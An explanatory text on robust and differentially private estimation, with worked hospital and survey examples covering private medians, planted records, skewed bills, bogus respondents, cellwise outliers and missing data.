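Dwork and Lei's propose-test-release method checks whether a statistic is stable on the table before publishing it. The hospital might propose that no single record can move its median by more than a day. It then counts how many records would have to change to make this false, adds noise to the count, and publishes the median with a little noise only if the noisy count is large enough. This gives the relaxed form of differential privacy, with a margin of error δ.

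### Working out a private median for seven patients

The inverse-sensitivity mechanism takes a more direct approach. For each possible answer t, it counts the smallest number of records that would have to change for the true answer to become t. It then publishes t with a probability proportional to

e^(−ε × changes/2),

so that answers requiring fewer changes are more likely.

Suppose seven patients stayed 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 days, and the hospital will publish a whole number from 0 to 30. The median is 5. Making it 6 takes one change, such as replacing the 5 with a 6. Making it 7 takes two changes, and making it 8 takes three. Any number above 8 takes four, because four of the seven stays must then be at least that long.

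| Published median | Changes needed | Probability at ε = 1 | Probability at ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 15% | 39% |
| 4 or 6 | 1 | 18% | 29% |
| 3 or 7 | 2 | 11% | 11% |
| 2 or 8 | 3 | 7% | 4% |
| Any other number | 4 | 49% | 17% |

The mechanism is private because altering one patient's record changes each count by at most one. Each weight and the total weight therefore change by a factor of at most e^(ε/2), so no probability changes by a factor of more than e^ε.

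With seven patients the result is nearly useless at ε = 1, but accuracy improves quickly as the table grows. If there were 101 patients for each of the seven lengths of stay, moving the median from 5 to 6 would take 51 changes. Even at ε = 0.1, the hospital would publish 5 with 86% probability, and 4 or 6 almost all the rest of the time. Laplace noise for the same ε would have a scale of 300 days.

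The published median also resists planted records. If an attacker adds 20 invented patients who stayed 30 days, the chance of publishing a median of 5 days falls only from 86% to 85%. The mean of the same data would rise from 5 to 5.7 days before any noise is added.

*Unifying Laplace Mechanism with Instance Optimality in Differential Privacy* (2025) summarises earlier proofs that this mechanism always does at least as well as smooth sensitivity, an older method that adds noise according to how sensitive the actual table is. Counting the changes is easy for a median but can be computationally very hard for other statistics. For robust regression, *Near Instance-Optimality in Differential Privacy* (Asi and Duchi, 2020) suggests drawing the answer approximately with a random search, which gives only the relaxed guarantee with a δ.

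### What the conversion costs

In general, the mechanism can convert any robust estimator into a private one. Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou (2023), in *From Robustness to Privacy and Back*, proved this for estimators whose answers stay within a known distance R of zero. Suppose such an estimator has an error of at most α, with a probability of at least 1 − β, even after an attacker changes

2(d ln(R/r + 1) + ln(1/β))/ε

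records, where r is a small rounding distance no larger than α. The private version then has an error of at most 4α with a probability of at least 1 − 2β.

For one attribute, with R = 300r and β = 1%, the estimator must tolerate about 21 changed records at ε = 1 and 206 at ε = 0.1. For 400 attributes with the same ratio of R to r, it must tolerate about 4,600 at ε = 1. If it can tolerate changes to 10% of the records (η = 10%), the dataset therefore needs at least 46,000 records at ε = 1, or 460,000 at ε = 0.1.

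Asi and colleagues also proved that this is close to the best possible for a small number of attributes. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the smallest error with ε-differential privacy is about the same as the smallest error when an attacker can change 1/ε records. Protecting patients at ε = 0.1 therefore reduces accuracy about as much as protecting the result against ten planted records. Propose-test-release is worse by a further factor of about 1/ε.

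Their proof doesn't cover how long the calculation takes. Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues (2022) independently discovered the same conversion in *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation* and showed that it can run in polynomial time, so the time doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the problem. This requires a robust estimator built with sum of squares, a technique that turns certain mathematical proofs into algorithms.

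For the mean of data with known covariance and tails no heavier than normal, their method needs about

d/α² + d/(αε) + d ln(R)/ε

records to reach an error of α plus a term roughly proportional to η. With 400 attributes, α = 0.1 and R = 1,000, this comes to about 47,000 records at ε = 1, of which 40,000 would be necessary without any privacy. At ε = 0.1 it is about 108,000. These figures leave out constants and further logarithms, so they show how the cost grows and shouldn't be used to plan a study.

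Hopkins and colleagues also remove the requirement for a known R when the estimator has a stronger form of robustness, but the guarantee is then the relaxed one with a δ. Polynomial-time algorithms can still be slow. Sum-of-squares methods have to solve large optimisation problems called semidefinite programs, and according to the 2017 paper on the practical filter, similar programs weren't feasible at the time with more than about a hundred dimensions.

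### How much robustness privacy provides

The conversion also works in the other direction. If a private estimator normally fails with probability β, group privacy ensures that it fails with probability at most e^(mε) × β after an attacker changes m records.

At ε = 1, the private median for 707 patients has about a 2 in 100 billion chance of being something other than 5. The privacy guarantee therefore keeps that chance below 1% for up to 20 changed records. Direct calculation gives a limit of 41, so the guarantee is cautious but useful.

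Differential privacy is much less useful against planted records when the estimator fails more often on clean data. *Privacy Induces Robustness* (Georgiev and Hopkins, 2022) showed that relying on it to tolerate a fixed share of planted records requires a failure probability that shrinks exponentially as the dataset grows. If 1% of 10,000 records are planted and ε = 1, the failure probability on clean data has to be about 4 in 10^46 to keep the risk of failure under attack below 1%. The relaxed form of differential privacy also requires an extremely small δ. Running an ordinary algorithm several times can reduce its failure rate, but every extra run of a private one uses up more of the privacy budget.

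Many of the best private estimators fail this rarely, and Georgiev and Hopkins point out that they are therefore robust without extra work. Fast private estimators often have higher failure rates. A fast one that failed this rarely would also be robust, and theorists have good reason to think that some problems have no fast robust estimator.

One example is estimating a mean that is nonzero in only k of the d attributes. With unlimited computing time, a private and robust estimator needs about k ln d records. Under a standard conjecture, fast robust algorithms and fast private algorithms with a low enough failure rate both need about k² records. For k = 100 and a million attributes, the requirement rises from roughly 1,400 records to 10,000, again ignoring constants.

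A hospital that needs both robustness and privacy should therefore start with a robust estimator and make it private. Starting with a private estimator and hoping it withstands planted records is riskier, unless its designers have published its failure probability.

### Newer methods and software

Most of these theorems are about the distribution the patients came from, but a hospital may only want to publish the average for its actual patients. There is then no sampling error, so any error from privacy or planted records is more noticeable. *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* (2026) shows that the conversion from robust to private estimators still works in this case, and applies it to means and linear regression.

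*Computationally tractable robust differentially private mean estimation* (2026) proposes the balloon mean, a simpler method that alternates between expanding a region around the current estimate and calculating a noisy mean. It has only a few settings, which are easy to interpret. The method copes with heavy tails, but the paper claims only "some robustness" to planted records, so it suits a data holder who expects few of them.

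For data collected under local differential privacy, *Robust Estimation of Sparse Numerical Vectors under Local Differential Privacy* (2026) gives a method for lists of numbers that are mostly zero, with an error limit that holds for every attack. If the attacker can choose whom to corrupt after seeing the data, the limit is larger by a factor of √ln n, where n is the number of participants. That factor is about 3.7 for a million participants. The paper also warns against Laplace noise in this setting, because a genuine report with Laplace noise can be any number, so a fake participant can send an enormous one without breaking the rules.

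For a single column, ordinary software is enough. R's mean function has a trim option, and Python's SciPy library has trim_mean. Setting either to 0.1 removes 10% of the records from each end. Excel's TRIMMEAN treats 0.1 as the total fraction to remove, so it removes only 5% from each end and breaks down at half the η.

For data with many columns, the analyst can use the practical filter whose code Diakonikolas and colleagues have published. It is research code, and the analyst has to supply η and make sure that the data roughly fit the filter's assumptions. As a quick check, the analyst can compare the filter's estimate with the column-by-column medians. If the two are further apart than planted records could cause at the assumed η, either η is too low or the genuine data aren't close to normal.

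## Where robust statistics fail: skewed, noisy and incomplete data

Hospital bills are rarely close to normally distributed, because most patients have modest bills and a few have enormous ones. A common model for such data is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the bills follow a normal curve. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 genuine bills with a median of $1,000, and their natural logarithms have a standard deviation of 1. The mean bill is then e^0.5 times the median, or about $1,650, and the standard deviation of the bills is about $2,160.

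Nobody has planted anything in this file, but every robust method gives a figure below the mean:

| Method | Result for the genuine bills |
|---|---|
| Mean | $1,650 |
| Median-of-means with 250 blocks (explained below) | about $1,600 |
| Mean after trimming 1% from each end | $1,530 |
| Mean after trimming 10% from each end | $1,240 |
| Mean after dropping boxplot outliers | $1,190 |
| Median | $1,000 |

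The median gives what a typical patient pays, but if the hospital multiplied it by 10,000 to set a budget, the budget would be $6.5 million short. Trimming more than the highest plausible η is sensible for symmetric data, but here every extra percent trimmed lowers the estimate.

An analyst can get round this by taking the logarithm of each bill. The median of the logarithms estimates their centre μ, the quartiles are used to estimate their standard deviation σ, and the estimated mean bill is e^(μ + σ²/2). If 5% of the bills are planted and enormous, this estimate rises from $1,650 to about $1,890, whereas the ordinary mean could rise without limit. But the formula holds only for lognormal data. If the largest genuine bills are larger than the lognormal model predicts, the estimate will be too low.

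### Boxplots for skewed data

The interquartile range (IQR) is the distance between the lower and upper quartiles. The usual boxplot rule flags any value more than 1.5 IQRs below the lower quartile or above the upper one, which is about 0.7% of normally distributed data. For the hospital's bills, the upper limit is about $4,140, and the rule flags 7.8% of genuine patients, who account for about a third of all spending.

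Hubert and Vandervieren (2008), in *An adjusted boxplot for skewed distributions*, proposed limits that depend on the medcouple, a robust measure of skewness. To calculate it, the analyst pairs every value above the median with every value below it. If the upper value is a distance a from the median and the lower one a distance b, the pair scores (a − b)/(a + b). The medcouple, MC, is the median of these scores. It is 0 for symmetric data and positive when the long tail is on the right, in which case the limits are

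Q₁ − 1.5e^(−4MC) × IQR and Q₃ + 1.5e^(3MC) × IQR,

where Q₁ and Q₃ are the quartiles.

The medcouple of the bills is about 0.4, which raises the upper limit to roughly $9,200. The rule then flags about 1.7% of genuine bills. The higher limit also lets an attacker plant larger bills without being flagged, such as one for $9,000.

Hubert and Vandervieren used simulations to choose the constants 3 and 4 so that the rule flags about 0.7% of clean data. According to Verardi and Vermandele (2016), in *Outlier identification for skewed and/or heavy-tailed unimodal multivariate distributions*, those simulations covered only distributions with a medcouple below 0.6, so the rule may flag a quite different share of severely skewed data. The rule also ignores how heavy the tails are.

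Allowing for skewness also lowers the breakdown point, because the skewness has to be estimated from the same data. Adjusted outlyingness, which allows for skewness across several attributes, breaks down at 25% (*Detection and treatment of outliers for multivariate robust loss reserving*, 2022). Verardi and Vermandele's alternative copes with heavier tails, but it estimates the distribution's shape from the 10th and 90th percentiles, and those estimates break down at 10%.

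In *ggskewboxplots*, Cavus (2025) compared several adjusted boxplots on simulated samples of 20 to 100 values. The ordinary boxplot often flagged genuine values and missed real outliers, while some of the adjusted versions made both errors much less often. However, the outliers were in the extreme tails, where an attacker who knows the rule would not put them. Cavus's formula for the medcouple is also wrong, since it equals about 1 for any dataset. An analyst who uses the package should compare its limits with those from another program, such as the Python package *RobPy* (2024), whose documentation has the correct limits.

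### Taking the median of block averages

Median-of-means is a robust method that still estimates the mean. The analyst splits the records at random into k equal blocks, averages each block and takes the median of the averages. A planted record can distort only the average of its own block. If a fraction η of the n records is planted, k must be more than 2ηn to ensure that more than half of the blocks are clean.

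If 100 of the 10,000 bills are planted, the analyst needs more than 200 blocks and might choose 250 blocks of 40. The planted bills land in about 83 of those blocks and, if they are all enormous, raise the result from about $1,600 to about $1,850.

At η = 10%, the analyst would need over 2,000 blocks, so each would contain fewer than five bills. An average of four skewed bills is still skewed, and the result for genuine data falls to roughly $1,400. With one bill per block, the method gives the ordinary median.

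de Juan and Mazuelas (2025), in *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination*, worked out how the error depends on the genuine data. The table shows the part of the error that more records can't remove, in standard deviations and without constant factors.

| Genuine data | Median-of-means | Best possible | Both at η = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any with finite variance | √η | √η | 0.10 and 0.10 |
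| Tails no heavier than normal, possibly skewed | η^(2/3) | η√ln(1/η) | 0.046 and 0.021 |
| Symmetric, such as a normal curve | η | η | 0.01 and 0.01 |

Median-of-means is as good as any method for heavy-tailed or symmetric data, but not for skewed data with light tails. It takes the median of the block averages, which differs from their mean when the averages are skewed.

The analyst also has to choose the number of blocks to suit the data. A number that is safe for heavy-tailed data gives an error of order √η even if the data are normal. The trimmed mean doesn't have this drawback if the analyst bases the share trimmed on η.

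Heavy tails don't require a separate defence. *Heavy-tailed Contamination is Easier than Adversarial Contamination* (2024) proves that any estimator that uses no randomness and is robust to planted records is also robust to heavy tails. But the error is still measured in standard deviations, which are large for heavy-tailed data. For the hospital's bills, 0.1 standard deviations is $216, or 13% of the mean.

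### A rare group that is mostly bogus

Even a robust estimator with a breakdown point of 50% can fail at a low η if the analyst looks at only part of the data. Suppose 5% of 10,000 survey respondents are bogus, and half of those claim to belong to a group whose true share is 1%. The survey then has 250 bogus members of the group and only 95 genuine ones, so 72% of the apparent members are bogus. If a share c of bogus respondents claim membership and the true share is g, the contamination rate within the group is

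ηc/(ηc + (1 − η)g).

With c = 50% and g = 1%, this exceeds one half once η reaches about 2%. The bogus members can then set the group's median answer to whatever they choose.

Researchers have found real groups like this. In Add Health, a long-running American study of adolescents, 253 respondents said they had used an artificial limb for more than a year. Interviewers who later met them could confirm only two, according to Litman, Rosen and colleagues (2023), in *Did people really drink bleach to prevent COVID-19?*

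A smaller share of false members in a group can also make results misleading. *'Mischievous responders' confound research on teens* (MPR News, 2014) describes a study in which 19% of the teenagers who said they were adopted were not. The false adoptees also gave extreme answers to other questions. Without them, the study no longer found a significant difference between adopted and other teenagers in drug use, drinking or skipping school, and the researchers had to retract it.

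The same problem affects estimates of rare behaviour. In 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reported that 4% of people in an online survey had drunk or gargled diluted bleach to prevent COVID-19. Litman and colleagues repeated the survey with 1,288 people and added checks, such as asking whether the respondent had ever suffered a fatal heart attack. Every report of swallowing a household cleaner came from someone who failed the checks. Several of the researchers work for CloudResearch, which sells the prescreening system that Pew tested. The sample was also too small to prove that nobody drank bleach. If 1,000 respondents were genuine and none of them had drunk it, the true rate could still be up to 0.3%.

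### When screening removes genuine minorities

Joseph Cimpian, who studies education policy, calls teenagers who give false answers as a joke "mischievous responders". To estimate their effect, he removes people who give several unlikely answers, such as being extremely tall, and checks how the results change. In a 2014 study, removing the most extreme 2% of respondents cut the gap in frequent suicidal thoughts between lesbian, gay, bisexual or questioning (LGBQ) teenagers and their heterosexual peers by more than two-thirds, according to the University of Illinois News Bureau.

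A larger study in 2018 got a different result on that question. Medical Xpress (2018) reports that bogus answers had inflated many estimates of the differences between LGBQ and heterosexual teenagers, but removing those answers barely changed the gaps in bullying, sadness and suicidal thoughts. The effect of bogus respondents on one survey therefore does not reliably predict their effect on another.

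Phillips, Felt and colleagues, in *A Response to Cimpian and Timmer (2020)*, object that this kind of screening can remove the people a study is about. Its list of suspicious answers included asthma, pregnancy and carrying a gun to school, and earlier research had linked all three to belonging to a sexual minority. They also point out that the 2018 study had to remove 10–20% of the data before the gaps changed significantly, and that nothing justifies one cut-off over another.

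A calculation supports their objection. Suppose every answer in a survey is true, and a health problem affects 20% of 1,000 minority teenagers and 10% of 9,000 others. A screen removes 30% of the people with the problem and 2% of those without it. The rates fall to 15.2% and 7.4%, so the gap shrinks from 10 points to under 8. A smaller gap after screening is therefore not evidence that the people removed were lying.

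Some rules for screening out false responses are certain to exclude genuine people if the sample is large enough. *Family Characteristics, Transgender Identity and Emotional Symptoms in Adolescence* classed anyone with a body mass index over 40 as a facetious respondent, along with anyone who reported extremely poor hearing, sight and mobility. Some teenagers are severely obese or severely disabled, and they are among the most important people to count in a health survey.

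Phillips and colleagues prefer questions with one correct answer, such as 2 + 2, because the answer shouldn't depend on whether someone belongs to a minority. Trap questions about impossible experiences, which did well in Pew's comparison, have the same advantage. Cimpian has also moved towards reducing the influence of suspicious answers. NYU Steinhardt's *Mischievous Responders* describes a later study that does this with machine learning and matching. A journal reviewed the study's methods in advance.

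If the data holder can contact people, checking the group's apparent members directly (345 in the example above) is better than any of these. This isn't always possible; for example, a researcher can't ask a teenager's parents whether their child is gay.

### A few bad cells in every column

The methods described so far treat a whole record as either good or bad. But an error may affect only one cell in a record, such as a patient's weight. If a share c of cells are bad, independently of one another, the share of records with at least one bad cell is 1 − (1 − c)^d, where d is the number of columns. Hubert, Raymaekers and Rousseeuw (2026), in *Cellwise Outliers*, calculate that with 5% bad cells this share is 51% for 14 columns and 97% for 70. A robust method that needs most records to be clean then has too few clean records to work with.

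An attacker can spread bad cells across more rows than chance would. In a table of 1,000 patients and 20 columns, she can alter 50 cells in each column, with no two in the same row. Every row then contains a bad cell, although only 5% of all cells have been altered.

She can also choose the altered values so that each row adds up to a million. With many robust estimators, including the geometric median, rotating the data rotates the estimate in the same way. Any such estimate of this table's centre must also add up to a million, however far that is from the true centre. Hubert and colleagues show that all estimators of this type break down when about 1/d of the cells in each column are bad.

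Taking the median of each column separately avoids this, since each column is still 95% genuine. But the errors of separate medians can add up, as in the earlier example with 400 attributes, and separate medians can't measure how columns are related.

Cell-by-cell methods try to find the bad cells and keep the rest of each record. One of them, Detect Deviating Cells (DDC), predicts each cell from the other columns and flags it if the actual value is far from the prediction. In a table of 297 cars, one car had an obviously wrong acceleration time of zero seconds. DDC flagged the width of another, a Fiat 500 Abarth, because it was small for a car with that speed and acceleration. A check of the width column alone would have passed it.

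Another method, cellMCD, treats suspicious cells as missing and estimates the averages and relationships from the remaining cells. It then uses these estimates to reassess which cells are suspicious, and repeats the process until the results settle. A penalty for each flagged cell stops it from discarding too many.

These methods make several assumptions:

- Most cells in every column are genuine. By default, cellMCD keeps at least 75% of each column.
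- The columns are related. If they aren't, the other columns provide no information about a cell.
- The genuine data are roughly normal, so the analyst has to transform skewed columns first.

Robust methods that check each cell against the rest of its record offer little protection against an invented patient whose age, weight and diagnosis all fit together. Anonymisation can also weaken these methods, because a patient's other details are harder to predict from a ten-year age band than from an exact age.

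### Noise in every record

Robust methods also do little about ordinary measurement error, which can affect every record. Suppose an analyst uses a blood test to predict a drug dose. If the true scores have a standard deviation of 1 and the test adds random error with a standard deviation of 0.5, the fitted slope shrinks to 1/(1 + 0.5²), or 80% of its true value. Robust regression has the same problem, because it relies on most records being accurate and here they are not.

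Noise also lets planted records shift the median further. If every genuine value contains noise with the same variance as the original data, the standard deviation and the median's maximum bias both grow by a factor of 1.41. For normal data with η = 10%, the maximum bias rises from 0.14 to 0.20 times the original standard deviation.

### Why values are missing

The effect of missing values depends on why they are missing. If a laboratory loses one blood sample in five by accident, the remaining results are still representative. If doctors test older patients less often but record everyone's age, the analyst can correct for this by comparing patients of the same age. Statisticians call the first situation "missing completely at random" and the second "missing at random".

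Missing answers are harder to handle when people leave a question blank because of what their answer would be, as when heavy drinkers skip a question about alcohol. Fear of identification can cause such gaps. *Are You a Boy or a Girl?* (Heinz, Költő and colleagues, 2023), a study of 54,833 adolescents, suggests that some leave the gender question blank because they fear losing their anonymity or don't conform to either gender. Anonymisation can also create such gaps, as when a data holder suppresses ages because they are unusual.

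If every value must lie between 0 and 1, an analyst can calculate the most that missing values could shift the mean without knowing why they are missing. Suppose 800 of 1,000 values are present and have a mean of 0.5, so they add up to 400. The 200 missing values add between 0 and 200, so the mean of all 1,000 lies between 0.4 and 0.6.

Suppose 40 of the values present are planted. They contribute between 0 and 40 to the total of 400, and only 960 records belong to real people. The true mean is therefore between (400 − 40)/960 = 0.375 and (400 + 200)/960 = 0.625. If the gaps were accidental, the analyst could ignore them, and the planted values would leave a range of only 0.474 to 0.526 (apart from random error). Not knowing why values are missing therefore widens the range more here than the planted records do.

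No such range exists for hospital bills, because a missing bill could be any size.

### Planted records in a table full of gaps

Missing values make planted records more powerful, because an attacker can fill in every column of her records. If each column is 20% complete and 1% of records are planted (η = 1%), planted values can make up 5% of the values present in a column.

Hu and Reingold (2020), in *Robust Mean Estimation on Highly Incomplete Data with Arbitrary Outliers*, show that an analyst can do about as well as this arithmetic allows. Let γ be the smallest share of records that have a value in any one column. For data with tails no heavier than normal, their method's error is of order

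(η/γ)√ln(γ/η),

however many columns there are. In the example, this is about 0.09 standard deviations, compared with 0.02 if the table were complete.

Their method starts with the median of each column. It fills the gaps with these medians plus random noise, applies a robust estimator for complete data, and uses the result to fill the gaps again. The whole procedure takes little longer than reading the table several times. But genuine values must outnumber planted ones in every column by a sufficient margin, and for this version the analyst must also know how variable each column is and that the columns are uncorrelated.

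The guarantee also assumes that whoever chooses the missing values does so without seeing them. Otherwise, accurate estimates can be impossible even if no one has planted false data. For example, if every value is either 0 or some unknown number, and only the zeros remain visible, the analyst can't learn the other number or the mean.

### Gaps that depend on the values

*Estimation Beyond Missing (Completely) at Random* (Ma, Verchand and colleagues, 2024) compares two problems in a single column of data. In the first, a share η of the records can contain anything. In the second, every visible value is genuine, but for some share of the records, the chance that a value is missing may depend on the value itself. Values in the remaining records are visible with probability q, whatever they are.

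With planted records, estimation becomes impossible once η reaches q/(1 + q), because the visible values can then include as many planted ones as genuine ones. This limit is 50% for complete data, 44% if q is 80%, and 17% if q is 20%.

Gaps that depend on the values do less damage. The table shows the errors, in standard deviations, for q = 80% when 10% of records are affected. These figures exclude constant factors and ordinary random error.

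| Genuine data | 10% planted | Gaps depend on the value in 10% of records |
|---|---|---|
| Finite variance | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| Normal, 10,000 records | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Normal, 1,000,000 records | 0.14 | 0.035 |

For normal data, the error in the last column keeps shrinking as the dataset grows, though very slowly. This is because a larger dataset contains values further out in the tails, where a smaller shift in the mean would show. If the true mean were higher by δ standard deviations, values x standard deviations above the centre would be about e^(δx) times as common. With these settings, the gaps can make some values at most 1.14 times as common as others, so at x = 3 they can hide a shift of at most ln(1.14)/3, or about 0.04 standard deviations.

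This approach depends on extreme values, which most robust estimators discard or give less weight because an attacker may have planted them. An analyst who faces both problems can't safely rely on it.

The analyst also needs some idea of how strongly a value affects its chance of being missing. Ma and colleagues cite an American income survey that researchers matched to social security records. People with low or high incomes responded less often, but the response rate stayed between 60% and 85% at every income. If the same limits applied to a yes-or-no question and half of the recorded answers were yes, the true share of yes answers would be between 41% and 59%. Without those limits, an overall response rate of 70% would allow anything from 35% to 65%.

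### The computing cost with many columns

Verchand, Pensia and colleagues (2026), in *High-dimensional estimation with missing data*, extend this analysis to normally distributed data with many columns (d), where each record is either completely visible or completely missing. For a fixed share of the records, whether a record is missing can depend on its values. With unlimited computing time, estimating the mean with a combined error of ρ standard deviations takes roughly d × e^(1/ρ²) records. The known fast methods need roughly d^(1/ρ²), and the paper proves that several broad classes of fast algorithms can't do much better.

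For 400 columns and an error of 0.5, these formulas give about 22,000 and 26 billion records. Both leave out constants, but the gap is too large for them to matter much. Even with unlimited computing time, halving the error to 0.25 would take about 3.6 billion records.

When data are missing, linear regression is much easier than estimating averages. Verchand and colleagues found a fast method that comes close to the best possible accuracy, even when which values are missing depends on both the outcome and the inputs. A hospital that wants to know how dose depends on a blood test may therefore be in a better position than one that wants the average of every column. None of these results allows for planted values.

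### When most records are planted

In the survey with 345 apparent members of a rare group, only 28% were genuine. No estimator can reliably give a single correct answer when so few records are genuine. Suppose 300 people claim to belong to a group, and 100 of them report smoking about 10 cigarettes a day, 100 about 20 and 100 about 30. If the analyst knows only that a third of the records are genuine, any of the three figures could be the true average.

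The analyst can still report all three. This is the idea of list-decodable estimation, which produces a short list of candidates and guarantees that at least one is close to the truth. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) examines how long the list must be for a given accuracy. For normal data with known covariance and a genuine share of 1 − η, a list with an error of at most ρ standard deviations needs no more than about

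e^(C × ln²(1/(1 − η))/ρ²)

candidates, where C is a constant. If C were 1, a genuine share of 28% would require about 5 candidates for an error of one standard deviation and about 650 for half of one. The algorithm that produces the list is also far too slow for most real tables.

A few verified records can be enough to choose from the list of candidates. *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates* (2025) describes this as semi-verified learning. For a single attribute, the analyst may do just as well by averaging the verified records and ignoring the rest. The list is more useful when there are many attributes. With 400 independent attributes, the average of ten verified patients has a combined error of about √(400/10), or 6.3 standard deviations. But to choose between two candidates, the analyst only needs to know where that average falls along the line joining the two candidates,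 and the error in that direction is about 1/√10, or 0.32. If 28% of the apparent members are genuine, the hospital would have to check about 36 of them to find those ten patients.
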